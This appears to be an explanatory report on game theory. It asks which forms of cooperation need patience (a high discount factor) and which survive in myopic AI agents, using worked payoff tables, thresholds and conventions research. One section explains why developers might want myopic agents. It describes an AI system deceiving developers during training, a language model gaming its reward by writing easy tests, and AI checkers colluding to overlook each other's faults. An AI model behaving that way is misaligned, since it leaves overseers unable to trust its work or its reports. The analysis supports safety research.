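# Which Kinds of Beneficial Cooperation Need Patience and Which Do Not

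## What patience, cooperation and myopia mean here

Game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what other parties choose. One of its oldest subjects is cooperation, in which parties who each pursue their own ends act in ways that leave all of them better off. Some cooperation lasts only because the parties expect to deal with each other again and care what happens when they do. Other cooperation does not need this expectation, because anyone who broke it would immediately be worse off. The difference has begun to matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers have proposed myopic AI agents, which are programs that act on their own towards a goal but give no weight to the later consequences of what they do.

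Two delivery robots meet in a narrow hospital corridor. They can pass if both keep to their left or both keep to their right. If one keeps left and the other right, they end up face to face and both deliveries run late. Once each robot expects the other to keep left, it does best by keeping left too, even if this is its last delivery and the two will never meet again.

Suppose two firms make parts for each other, and each leaves the exchange to a purchasing agent, which may be a person or a program. Both firms have paid in advance, and each agent must decide whether to send sound parts or cheap ones that will pass a quick inspection. Sending cheap parts saves money whatever the other side sends. Agents normally don't do it because a firm that receives bad parts will send bad parts in next month's order or take its business elsewhere. That reason disappears if there is no next month or if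 the agents don't care about it.

The worry is much older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells a version from Thomas Hobbes, in which you help me build my house in return for my promise to help with yours. Once my house is built, I can break the promise and keep the benefit of your labour. Hobbes wanted a government to punish promise-breakers, so that cheating would leave them worse off than keeping their word. The threat of punishment changes the parties' incentives today, but only if they give some weight to the future, since a fine due next week would not deter someone who gave no weight to next week.

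### The two games

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) says that specifying a game requires the players, their choices, the outcomes those choices jointly produce, and the payoffs. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, whether or not money is involved. A one-shot game is an interaction treated as having no later rounds. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can base its next move on what happened before. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

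Here is the corridor as a one-shot game, with the first robot's payoff listed first.

| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps left | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First robot keeps right | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both robots to keep left, and also for both to keep right. In a third, worse equilibrium, each robot picks a side by coin toss, and they block each other half the time. A game with several equilibria, in which players do best by matching their choices, is a coordination game. The robots may have trouble settling on a side, but once they have, neither can gain by switching on its own.

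The trade in parts has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, where "cooperate" means sending sound parts and "defect" means sending cheap ones. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from Albert Tucker's story in which a prosecutor invites two prisoners to inform on each other. The payoffs below come from Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

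| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for the second agent, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. In this report, a dilemma is any game in which all agents gain if all cooperate, but each gains now by defecting.

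Only the order of the four payoffs matters in the one-shot game. The definition also requires mutual cooperation to yield more than the average of the best and worst payoffs (3 against 2.5), so that the agents cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other. The exact sizes of the payoffs start to matter when an agent has to weigh a gain today against a loss next month.

Repeating the trade is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both agents know there will be exactly twelve orders. Both defect on the twelfth because no orders follow it. Since they expect this, cooperating on the eleventh would bring no later benefit, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first. It fails if the agents never have reason to think that the current order is the last, which is why most work on repeated games assumes no known last round.

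### The discount factor

Axelrod gives two reasons why the next round counts for less than this one. Players tend to value a payoff less the later it arrives, and they may not meet again, because one of them moves away, changes jobs or goes bankrupt. The discount factor, written δ (or γ in some papers), can account for both. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next round. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next round and 0.81 if it comes the round after. An endless run of 1s starting this round is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 2 when δ is 0.5.

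According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Nash pointed out in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft that the analysis is the same whether a game without a fixed end has a fixed chance of stopping after each round or a fixed rate of interest on payoffs. Where both apply, δ is the value of the next round's payoff relative to this round's, multiplied by the chance of another round. An agent that values next month's payoff at 95% of this month's, and sees an 80% chance of another order, has a δ of 0.76.

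For someone in charge of real agents, though, the two readings suggest different ways to change δ. Training an agent to ignore the future lowers δ by making the agent impatient. Never pairing the same two agents twice lowers δ by removing the chance of another round, and even perfectly patient agents will then defect on each other as myopic ones would, unless other agents learn how they behaved. Making repeat encounters more likely raises δ. Axelrod notes that turnover in the United States Congress fell from about 40% every two years in the republic's first four decades to 20% or less by the time of his book, which made it much more likely that a member who did a colleague a favour would still be dealing with that colleague later.

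To see how δ affects the purchasing agents, suppose the second agent sends sound parts until it first receives cheap ones, then sends cheap parts forever. If the first agent always cooperates, it gets 3 every round. If it defects, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round.

| δ | Value of always cooperating | Value of defecting from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
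| 0 | 3 | 5 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth more than twice as much as cheating. At 0.3, cheating is worth more, even with the harshest retaliation the game permits. The critical discount factor is the smallest δ at which a given form of cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Here it lies between 0.3 and 0.9, while for the corridor robots it is zero.

### What patience makes possible

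Game theorists call the central result about repeated games the folk theorem because it circulated among them in the 1950s before anyone published it. The theorem is that if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as it gives each player a higher average payoff than the others could hold that player down to. In the parts trade, that floor is 1, since an agent can always secure 1 by defecting.

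Many patterns of play give both agents more than that floor. In one, both send sound parts every time. In another, one agent cheats on every fifth order and the other puts up with it, because an average of 2.4 still beats 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mutual cooperation can take up any fraction of the rounds, from none to all. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are, because neither gains by sending sound parts to a partner that will never reciprocate.

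An observer who knows that two agents are patient enough to cooperate knows what they could sustain, but rather little about what they will do. This matters when estimating how much would be lost if agents were myopic. Without patience, honest trade is impossible, but the agents lose something only if they would otherwise have traded honestly.

### Memory, goodwill and planning

People often confuse patience with other qualities that help cooperation, of which memory is the easiest to separate. Tit for tat, the strategy that won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. To follow it, an agent must recognise its partner and remember one move. A patient agent without that much memory cannot punish anyone, so its partners can cheat it safely. But an agent with a δ of 0 may have a complete record of past orders and still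 send cheap parts, because nothing in the record changes what it gains today.

Goodwill changes the payoffs. Suppose each purchasing agent counts the other's payoff as fully as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to each, mutual defection 2, and either of the lopsided outcomes 5. Cooperating is now best whatever the other does (6 against 5, or 5 against 2), even if the two never deal with each other again, so they no longer face a dilemma. For this reason Axelrod treats the payoffs as already including whatever concern the players have for each other, and asks what happens when that concern does not remove the dilemma. His best-known case involves no goodwill. Along parts of the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches held back from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, against their commanders' orders. Facing the same small units for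 long stretches was enough to sustain this restraint.

The last confusion, between patience and skill at planning, causes the most trouble with AI. An agent can be very good at predicting what will happen later and have no stake in it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training AI agents that rewards each step only for its own immediate score, which the paper notes is the same as setting the discount factor to zero. An agent trained this way may know how to set up a trick that pays off three steps later, but it has no reason to do so because the later payoff does not count in its choice.

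Axelrod, in a chapter written with the biologist William Hamilton, argues that reciprocity can also evolve among organisms with no foresight. Bacteria, for example, respond to what their neighbours do, and natural selection favours those whose behaviour draws helpful responses, because they leave more descendants. Future payoffs still have to matter, but they can do so through the process that shaped the agent instead of through the agent's own reasoning. Training could plausibly play the same part for an AI agent. An agent that has learned from its total reward over many rounds might return favours out of something like habit, without calculating what a favour will bring.

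### Why anyone would want a myopic agent

A myopic agent gives no weight to consequences beyond a set limit, or, in the strictest case, beyond its present action. A myopia rule requires developers to train or build agents this way, with the limit stated.

One reason is deception. An AI system with aims its developers would reject might behave well during training in order to pursue those aims afterwards. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post from the AI safety research community, treats this as giving up reward now for more reward later. In its toy example, an agent can press a button that gains it 1 point in the present training episode but loses it 10 points in the next. An agent that holds back is making the same kind of trade as a deceptive system, while an agent with a δ of 0 presses the button every time.

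The toy example also suggests that reducing patience only partway could be the worst choice. An agent with a δ of 0.3 counts the later loss as 3 points, which outweighs the 1 point on offer, so it holds back. But a δ of 0.3 was too low to keep the purchasing agents honest. A rule that cut patience to that level would destroy the trade and leave the deceiver's incentive in place. Both sets of numbers are invented, so this proves nothing about real systems, but it is a reason to doubt that a small cut in patience brings a small gain in safety.

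Farquhar and colleagues tested a related worry. They had a language model write tests for a piece of code and then write the code that those tests would grade. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass. When each step was trained only on its own reward, writing easy tests no longer increased the model's reward, and its code did better on independent tests. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they thought limited. They also expected it to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent kept from harmful strategies that humans cannot follow will also miss good strategies of that kind.

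The other main reason is collusion. Cooperation benefits those who take part but sometimes harms everyone else. Axelrod's example is an industry with two large firms, each of which keeps its prices high because it expects the other to do the same, at the customers' expense. Either could win business today by undercutting the other, but neither does because a price war would follow. Pricing agents that cared only about today's sales would undercut. The same applies to AI systems that developers set to check one another's work. If they meet repeatedly, each could overlook the other's faults now in return for leniency later, but a myopic checker would have no reason to make that trade.

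But the price-fixers and the honest traders are playing the same game. *Open Problems with Myopia* lists always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, even against a copy of oneself, as a desirable trait for an agent. Two purchasing agents built to that specification would send each other cheap parts on every order, while the robots in the corridor would still pass each other. How much useful cooperation a myopia rule would prevent among real agents therefore depends on how much of it resembles the trade in parts rather than the corridor.

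## How to test whether a form of cooperation needs patience

Most arrangements among real agents are harder to classify than the corridor and the trade in parts. Two scheduling agents that give way to each other over a meeting room might be trading favours or following a convention, and their logs could look similar either way. The test is whether an agent that stopped giving way would gain at first. If it would, only a later loss can hold it to the arrangement, and a short calculation gives the smallest discount factor at which that loss is large enough to deter it.

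### The procedure

1. State what each party does when the cooperation works, precisely enough that an observer could spot a departure. "Both agents send sound parts on every order" will do. "The firms have a good relationship" won't.
2. For each party, find v, its payoff per round while everyone keeps to this behaviour.
3. Find d, the most the party could get in a single round by choosing freely while all the others keep to theirs. Staying put counts as one of the options, so d is never lower than v.
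4. Find p, the party's payoff per round after cooperation has broken down.
5. If d equals v, the party needs no patience and its threshold is zero. Otherwise, compute (d − v)/(d − p).
6. Take the largest result over all the parties. This is the critical discount factor.

If d is higher than v and p is no lower than v, the party loses nothing when cooperation breaks down, so the threat of a breakdown can't keep the party cooperating, however patient it is.

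### Where the formula comes from

The formula assumes that after a single defection, everyone stops cooperating and plays an equilibrium of the one-shot game forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger, and the second purchasing agent used it in the previous section.

A party that keeps cooperating gets v in every round, which is worth v/(1 − δ). A party that defects gets d once and p in every later round, which is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

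v/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − p).

The numerator is the gain from defecting once. The denominator is that same gain plus v − p, the loss in each round afterwards. So the threshold is higher when the gain is larger relative to the loss per round.

It doesn't matter which round the party defects in, because every round of working cooperation looks like the one before. The threat to return to the one-shot equilibrium is also credible, because nobody gains by being the only one to deviate from it. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory: Repeated Games*, shows that James Friedman's 1971 version of the folk theorem rests on the same threat.

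### Four games worked through

For the trade in parts, the formula gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At that value, honesty and cheating are both worth 6, because cheating brings 5 now and a stream worth 1 later.

In a donation game, each of two agents can give up 1 point to give the other 5. If both give, each gets 4. An agent that only receives gets 5, and if neither gives, both get 0. The patience threshold is the amount the giver loses divided by the amount the recipient gains, which here is 1/5. Fairly impatient agents can therefore keep exchanging favours that take little from the giver and help the recipient a lot.

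Suppose three agents play a public-goods game. Each holds 1 unit and can put it into a common pot, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. If all contribute, each gets 1.5. If one keeps its unit while the other two contribute, it gets 2, which is its own 1 plus a third of the multiplied pot of 3. If nobody contributes, each keeps 1. The threshold is (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1), which is again 0.5.

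In the corridor, which is a matching game, d equals v because neither robot gains by switching sides alone.

| Game | v | d | p | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in parts | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Donation, cost 1 and benefit 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Public goods, three players, multiplier 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corridor | 3 | 3 | does not matter | 0 |

In all four games the parties face the same payoffs, which is often not true of real arrangements. Suppose the second firm finds sound parts expensive to make and earns only 2 from honest trade, with its other payoffs unchanged. Its threshold is then (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75, and that becomes the threshold for the trade, even though the first firm's is still 0.5.

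Parties may also differ in patience. According to *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010), grim trigger is then an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma only if each player's own discount factor is above a threshold, so a patient partner can't make up for a myopic one. If half the purchasing agents in a market were myopic, honest trade would fail in every pair that included at least one of them.

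The threshold can change with the choice of punishment payoff p. Returning to the one-shot equilibrium is the harshest punishment available in a prisoner's dilemma, but other games allow harsher ones. *Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) gives an example in which two firms each choose a low, medium or high output. Both get 10 if they keep output low, the best deviation pays 15, and the one-shot equilibrium pays 7, so the formula gives a threshold of 5/8. If the firms instead respond to a deviation by both choosing high output for one round, at a loss of 15 each, and then return to low output, the threshold drops to 3/5. A punishment designed to hurt mainly the deviator lowers it to 4/7.

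So the formula can overstate how much patience an arrangement needs, but it is always right about whether the arrangement needs any. If d is higher than v, an agent with a δ of 0 will defect whatever the others threaten, and if d equals v for everyone, the arrangement is already a one-shot equilibrium. Someone who only wants to know which arrangements a ban on all patience would destroy can skip estimating p, which is usually the hardest number to get.

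### Taking turns

An observer is most likely to misjudge turn-taking. Suppose two agents must use the same data format for a joint job, but each works better in its own format.

| | Second agent uses format B | Second agent uses format A |
|---|---|---|
| First agent uses format A | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| First agent uses format B | 7, 10 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) uses these payoffs to test AI agents built on large language models. If the agents always use format A, the first gets 10 every time and the second gets 7. If they alternate, each averages 8.5.

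Alternation needs no patience, although it looks like an exchange of favours in which the first agent accepts 7 today so that the second will accept 7 tomorrow. On a day when both are due to use format B, the first agent gets 7 by going along and 0 by insisting on format A. It would rather have 10, but it can't get 10 by changing only its own choice. Its d is therefore 7, the same as its v. The second agent is in the same position on the other days, so the critical discount factor is zero.

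Slantchev's notes contain the general proof. If the players follow any sequence of one-shot equilibria whatever happens, nothing a player does today affects what the others do later. Each player's best choice is therefore the one with the highest payoff today, which is its part in today's equilibrium. Modica (2025) points out that repeating a one-shot equilibrium is also an equilibrium when the game has a known end.

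To alternate, the agents need some way to know whose turn it is. A shared clock is enough (format A on odd days, format B on even days), and so is remembering yesterday's format. Erasing the agents' memory between jobs and giving them no clock would therefore stop them from alternating, but setting δ to 0 would not.

People in experiments often start taking turns, and seeing what the other player is doing seems to help. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a related game in which two players must pick different rewards, one larger than the other. It draws on experiments by Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone, in which pairs took turns far more often when each player could watch the other moving towards a reward before either had committed.

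Early language models had trouble alternating. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a program that simply alternated, and GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round on. When they had it predict before choosing, it began to alternate from the sixth. An agent that cared only about the current round would have alternated as soon as it acted on a correct prediction, so a lack of patience doesn't explain GPT-4's failure to alternate.

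A small change to the game makes patience necessary. Suppose each agent could also do a smaller job alone, worth 8 whatever the other does. An agent now gives up 1 by going along on its bad day. If it refuses and both work alone from then on, it gets 8 every round, whereas keeping to the turns gives it 7, then 10, then 7, and so on. The simple formula doesn't apply because v changes from round to round, but comparing the two streams directly gives a threshold of 0.5. Anyone testing a real turn-taking arrangement should carefully check what each party could do alone on its bad days.

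### When cooperating is also the safer choice

The critical discount factor shows whether honest trade can last between agents that already expect it from each other. An agent with a new partner must also decide whether to start honestly. Suppose δ is 0.55, just above the threshold for the trade in parts, and each agent either follows grim trigger, which starts honestly, or cheats from the start. These are the total payoffs to the agent making the choice.

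| | Partner starts honestly | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Start honestly | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Always cheat | 6.2 | 2.2 |

Patience turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game. Each agent's best reply is now to do what its partner does, so mutual honesty and mutual cheating are both equilibria. Mutual honesty is better for the agents but riskier, and the payoffs don't guarantee that they will reach it.

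An agent with no idea which kind of partner it faces might treat both kinds as equally likely. Starting honestly is then worth 3.9 on average and cheating is worth 4.2, so cheating is the safer choice even though honest trade is an equilibrium. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls grim trigger risk dominant when it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to be either kind.

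The discount factor at which this happens has its own formula. Write T for the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R for mutual honesty, P for mutual cheating and S for being honest with a cheat. Against an honest partner, starting honestly earns R/(1 − δ), and cheating earns T + δP/(1 − δ). Against a cheat, starting honestly earns S + δP/(1 − δ), and cheating earns P/(1 − δ). Adding the two cases with equal weight, starting honestly is at least as good if (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, which means

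δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

For the trade in parts, this is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. In the donation game, it is twice the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the benefit, which is 0.33 for a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) also finds this formula.

Unlike the critical discount factor, this risk-dominance threshold depends on S. Suppose a firm that sends sound parts and gets cheap ones back has to halt its production line, so that S is −5 instead of 0. Honest trade can still last at a δ of 0.5, since neither agent ever gets S while both are honest. But the risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8, because the first honest shipment to an unknown partner is now much riskier.

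Two lines of theory lead to the same threshold. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derived it from axioms about which equilibrium players should choose, and found that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) reached it by measuring how risky cooperation is compared with always defecting. The wider experimental record also supports taking this risk into account. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) found high cooperation only where cooperating was the better choice even for players quite unsure that their partners would cooperate.

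Even a δ above both thresholds doesn't guarantee cooperation. In an experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), δ was 0.8 and the thresholds were 0.35 and 0.65. People cooperated with an AI partner in 49% of rounds without a chat beforehand and in 84% with one.

For real agents, it may be more useful to ask how confident an agent must be that its partner is honest before honesty becomes the better choice. In the trade in parts, a one-in-seven chance is enough at a δ of 0.8, but the agent needs a chance of about 69% at 0.55. A rule that cut δ from 0.8 to 0.55 would leave honest trade possible in theory, but it would probably stop many pairs of strangers from starting to trade honestly.

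If an agent knows its partner's strategy, this worry disappears and only the critical discount factor matters. In the experiment in *Facing the Grim Truth*, people play against a robot that they know follows grim trigger. Developers could do something similar by publishing a fixed trading policy for their agents, if others had reason to believe the agents would follow it.

### What moves the threshold

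So far every party has seen every defection at once, but often it can't. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) gives the example of firms that observe the market price but not each other's output, so a low price might mean cheating or weak demand. Suppose a buyer of parts traces a bad shipment to its maker only with probability q, and never blames an honest one. A cheat then loses the trade only with probability q, and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + q). It is 0.5 if the buyer always finds out, 0.67 if it finds out half the time and 0.8 if it finds out one time in four. Delay also raises the threshold, to 0.79 if a firm can send cheap parts three times before its partner responds.

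False alarms can also end cooperation. If each month carries a 5% chance that one firm wrongly believes the other has cheated, a trade that relies on grim trigger has a 54% chance of surviving twelve months. Milder punishment avoids this but requires more patience. In the trade in parts, responding to cheating by defecting for two orders and then forgiving works only if δ is at least 0.62. Retaliating for a single order is never enough, because the partner loses no more than it gained by cheating. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) identifies a strategy that copes better with mistakes, in which each player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and chooses at random otherwise. An equilibrium in this strategy exists when δ is above the risk-dominance threshold.

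Patience and good monitoring can partly substitute for each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit on how strong players' incentives can be, given their patience, the precision of what they observe and how much their payoffs vary. In a laboratory experiment, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, found that payoffs fell as the signals of players' actions got noisier. None of this applies to the corridor, where robots need no monitoring because they have no reason to deviate.

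Adding players can raise or lower the critical discount factor. In the public-goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, going from three players to six raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it puts in. If instead every unit in the pot returns 0.5 to each member regardless of group size, six players need only 0.2, because each loses much more if cooperation breaks down. In Ray's model of price competition, larger groups also need more patience, since n firms need a δ of at least 1 − 1/n to keep prices up. But *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) points to other standard models of competing firms in which larger groups need less patience.

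Starting to cooperate gets riskier in larger groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept the critical discount factor the same for groups of two to nine, so only this risk changed. If each of the others is as likely to cheat as to follow grim trigger, a player who cooperates has a 1 in 2 chance that cooperation survives the first round in a pair, and a 1 in 256 chance in a group of nine. In their basic version of the game, the risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.67 for two players to 0.996 for nine. Average cooperation across their games fell from 57% to 13%. According to Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), how members meet, what they can learn about each other and which punishments they can use also matter in large groups.

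Longer gaps between rounds lower δ but do not change the threshold. The agent from the previous section had a δ of 0.76 per monthly order. If orders came every two months, its δ per order would be 0.58, which is above the critical discount factor but below the risk-dominance threshold. If orders came quarterly, it would be 0.44, and honest trade would no longer be an equilibrium. Very short gaps raise δ. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's games, participants could change their choice at any moment. The games had an expected length of 60 seconds and a computer recorded play every tenth of a second, so δ was above 0.998.

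In a dilemma, a known last round usually prevents cooperation, whatever the value of δ. The reasoning that undid the twelve-order trade, which game theorists call backward induction, relies on the last order having only one equilibrium. When the last round has several equilibria, players can use a better one to reward earlier cooperation. In an example of Ray's, two players meet exactly twice. Cooperating in the first round pays 5 each, and a defector would get 6. The second round has one equilibrium that pays 4 each and another that pays 1 each. If they agree to play the better one only after mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 5 + 4δ and defecting 6 + δ, so players with a δ of at least 1/3 are patient enough to cooperate, even though they know the second round is the last.

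Some theorists doubt that agents reason backwards so strictly. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes an equilibrium concept in which a player who becomes less likely to cooperate in the last round also becomes less likely to cooperate in earlier ones. Cooperation can then survive a known end if the game is long enough for the punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting. This might describe an agent that follows one general habit throughout. But the language-model agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) did respond to the end of the game. A measure of trust fitted to their behaviour rose during the game, then collapsed as the last rounds approached.

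### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to assume that if two agents do better together than apart, each must be tempted to cheat. An analyst who tries to name the temptation will discover the mistake on finding that d equals v. Akata and colleagues had language models play 1,224 repeated games drawn from the known families of two-player, two-choice games. Only 63 were of the prisoner's dilemma type, while in 324 both players' best choices led to the best result for both. These figures come from a catalogue of possible games, so they don't show how often dilemmas arise in practice, but they are a reason not to assume one.

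Repetition also doesn't prove that a form of cooperation needs patience. Agents that meet daily may use their history only to predict each other, as the agents sharing a data format do. One can usually tell by asking whether each agent would act the same way if it knew today's meeting was the last. If so, the agents are using their history as information, and the threat of later punishment isn't what keeps them cooperating.

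Analysts can also get the numbers wrong. They may set d too high by letting several parties change their choices at once. The first agent in the format game would gain if both switched to format A on a format B day, but d is its payoff when only its own choice changes. They may also set p too low by using the worst payoff in the table. With p at 0, the trade in parts appears to need a δ of only 0.4, but an agent's floor in that game is 1. And if they average the thresholds of unequal parties, they will miss the one party that is going to defect.

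The most serious mistake for a myopia rule is counting future consequences in today's payoff. A manager asked what a purchasing agent gains by cheating may well answer "nothing, we'd lose the customer". Entering that answer in the table makes d equal to v, so the trade appears to need no patience. But the loss would come next month, and a myopic agent would not count it. The payoffs for v and d should include only what the agent would get if nobody ever responded to what it did.

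## Coordination and conventions without patience

The corridor has a critical discount factor of zero, so a robot with no regard for the future will keep left as long as it expects the others to. In a hospital where the custom already exists, the robot has reason to expect this. Two new robots without a custom face the same payoffs but have no reason to expect left rather than right. Agents without patience therefore need something besides the payoffs to make their expectations match.

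### Matching without a history

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. If both chose at random, they would match once in a hundred tries on average. People often choose 1, 50 or 100, because these numbers stand out and each person expects the other to notice that too. Schelling called a choice like this a focal point.

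All hundred matching pairs are equilibria with the same payoff, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer 50 to 37. A focal point works through expectations alone, so it can work in a single round, with nobody to reward or punish afterwards. An agent with a δ of 0 can use it as well as a patient one, but the agent and its partner must share a sense of what stands out.

Aharon and colleagues tested whether language models have this. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, people picked an answer, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to match their partner. The researchers put the same questions to more than 20 models, 90 times each, shuffling the order of the answers. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen respondents would agree and multiplied it by the number of options,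 so random choice would score about 1.

When the instruction was only to pick, the models agreed with each other more than people did. This lead shrank when the instruction was to guess or to match. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where they used several kinds of cue, including cultural ones, while the models tended to choose the most central option.

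More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't help with matching when the order is random. A prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to people worked much better, and with it the models did as well as people or better on both sets of questions.

The models' success at picking is probably less impressive than it looks, because copies of one model have the same habits and will often agree without trying to. Aharon and colleagues found that coordination improved substantially when all the models came from the same family. An operator running one model throughout a warehouse can expect some of this agreement by default, but no one can rely on it in a market with agents from several developers.

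### What keeps a convention in place

The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969). Slightly simplified, Lewis's definition counts a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention if, whenever a certain situation recurs:

1. almost everyone conforms to it;
2. almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
3. almost everyone prefers to conform, and prefers that any other member conform, provided that the rest do;
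4. some other regularity would have served, because people would have preferred to conform to that one if the rest had;
5. all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The third condition contains the test from the previous section. If everyone prefers to conform when the others do, then d equals v. Honest trade in parts fails this condition because an agent whose partner sends sound parts would rather send cheap ones. If each order is treated as a one-shot game, the two firms are not following a convention in Lewis's sense, however long they have traded honestly. Taking turns with a data format is a convention in that sense.

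Lewis's third condition also requires that each party want the others to conform, which an equilibrium doesn't require. A robot that strays to the right blocks both itself and the robot coming the other way, so each robot has a reason to want the others to keep to the convention. Conventions are easy to maintain because nobody gains from a breach.

But none of the five conditions requires a convention to be the best one available, so a group can satisfy all of them while using a format that every member would gladly replace.

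### How a convention forms

Lewis thought that people mostly base their expectations on precedent, expecting others to do what worked last time. The economist Peyton Young turned this into a model in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). In each round, the model randomly draws one agent for each role in the game. Each agent looks at a random sample of recent choices by agents in the other role and chooses the best reply, as if the sample showed how its partner will behave. The agent doesn't consider how its choice will affect anyone later, and the model has no discount factor.

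Suppose northbound and southbound robots meet in the corridor. Each checks two of the last six choices by robots going the other way. If both were left, it keeps left, and if both were right, it keeps right. If it sees one of each, the two sides are equally good, so it tosses a coin. No custom exists yet during the first six meetings.

| Meeting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
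| Northbound | left | right | left | right | right | left |
| Southbound | right | left | left | right | left | right |

Four of the six meetings ended with the robots face to face, and the record has three lefts and three rights in each direction. Here is one way the next seven meetings could go.

| Meeting | Northbound sees | Northbound keeps | Southbound sees | Southbound keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
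| 7 | left, left | left | left, right | right (coin) | blocked |
| 8 | left, left | left | left, left | left | pass |
| 9 | right, left | left (coin) | left, left | left | pass |
| 10 | left, left | left | left, left | left | pass |
| 11 | left, left | left | left, left | left | pass |
| 12 | right, left | left (coin) | left, left | left | pass |
| 13 | left, left | left | left, left | left | pass |

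At meeting 7 the northbound robot happens to draw two lefts and keeps left, but the choice that drops out of the record is also a left, so the record stays balanced. At meeting 8 a new northbound left replaces an old right, so the next southbound robot is more likely to draw a left. By meeting 12 the southbound robots can draw only lefts. After meeting 13 the record contains only lefts in both directions, so every later robot will draw two lefts and keep left. With different luck at the start, the hospital would have ended up keeping right.

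Young proved that play in games like this one is certain to settle on a convention eventually if each agent samples a small enough part of the record, and a third is small enough here. The sampling has to be partial because robots that all saw the whole record could keep reacting in the same way and dodge from side to side together.

### Conventions in populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran something close to this process with real models. They repeatedly paired agents at random from populations of 24 copies of one model. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions, but nobody told it that it belonged to a population.

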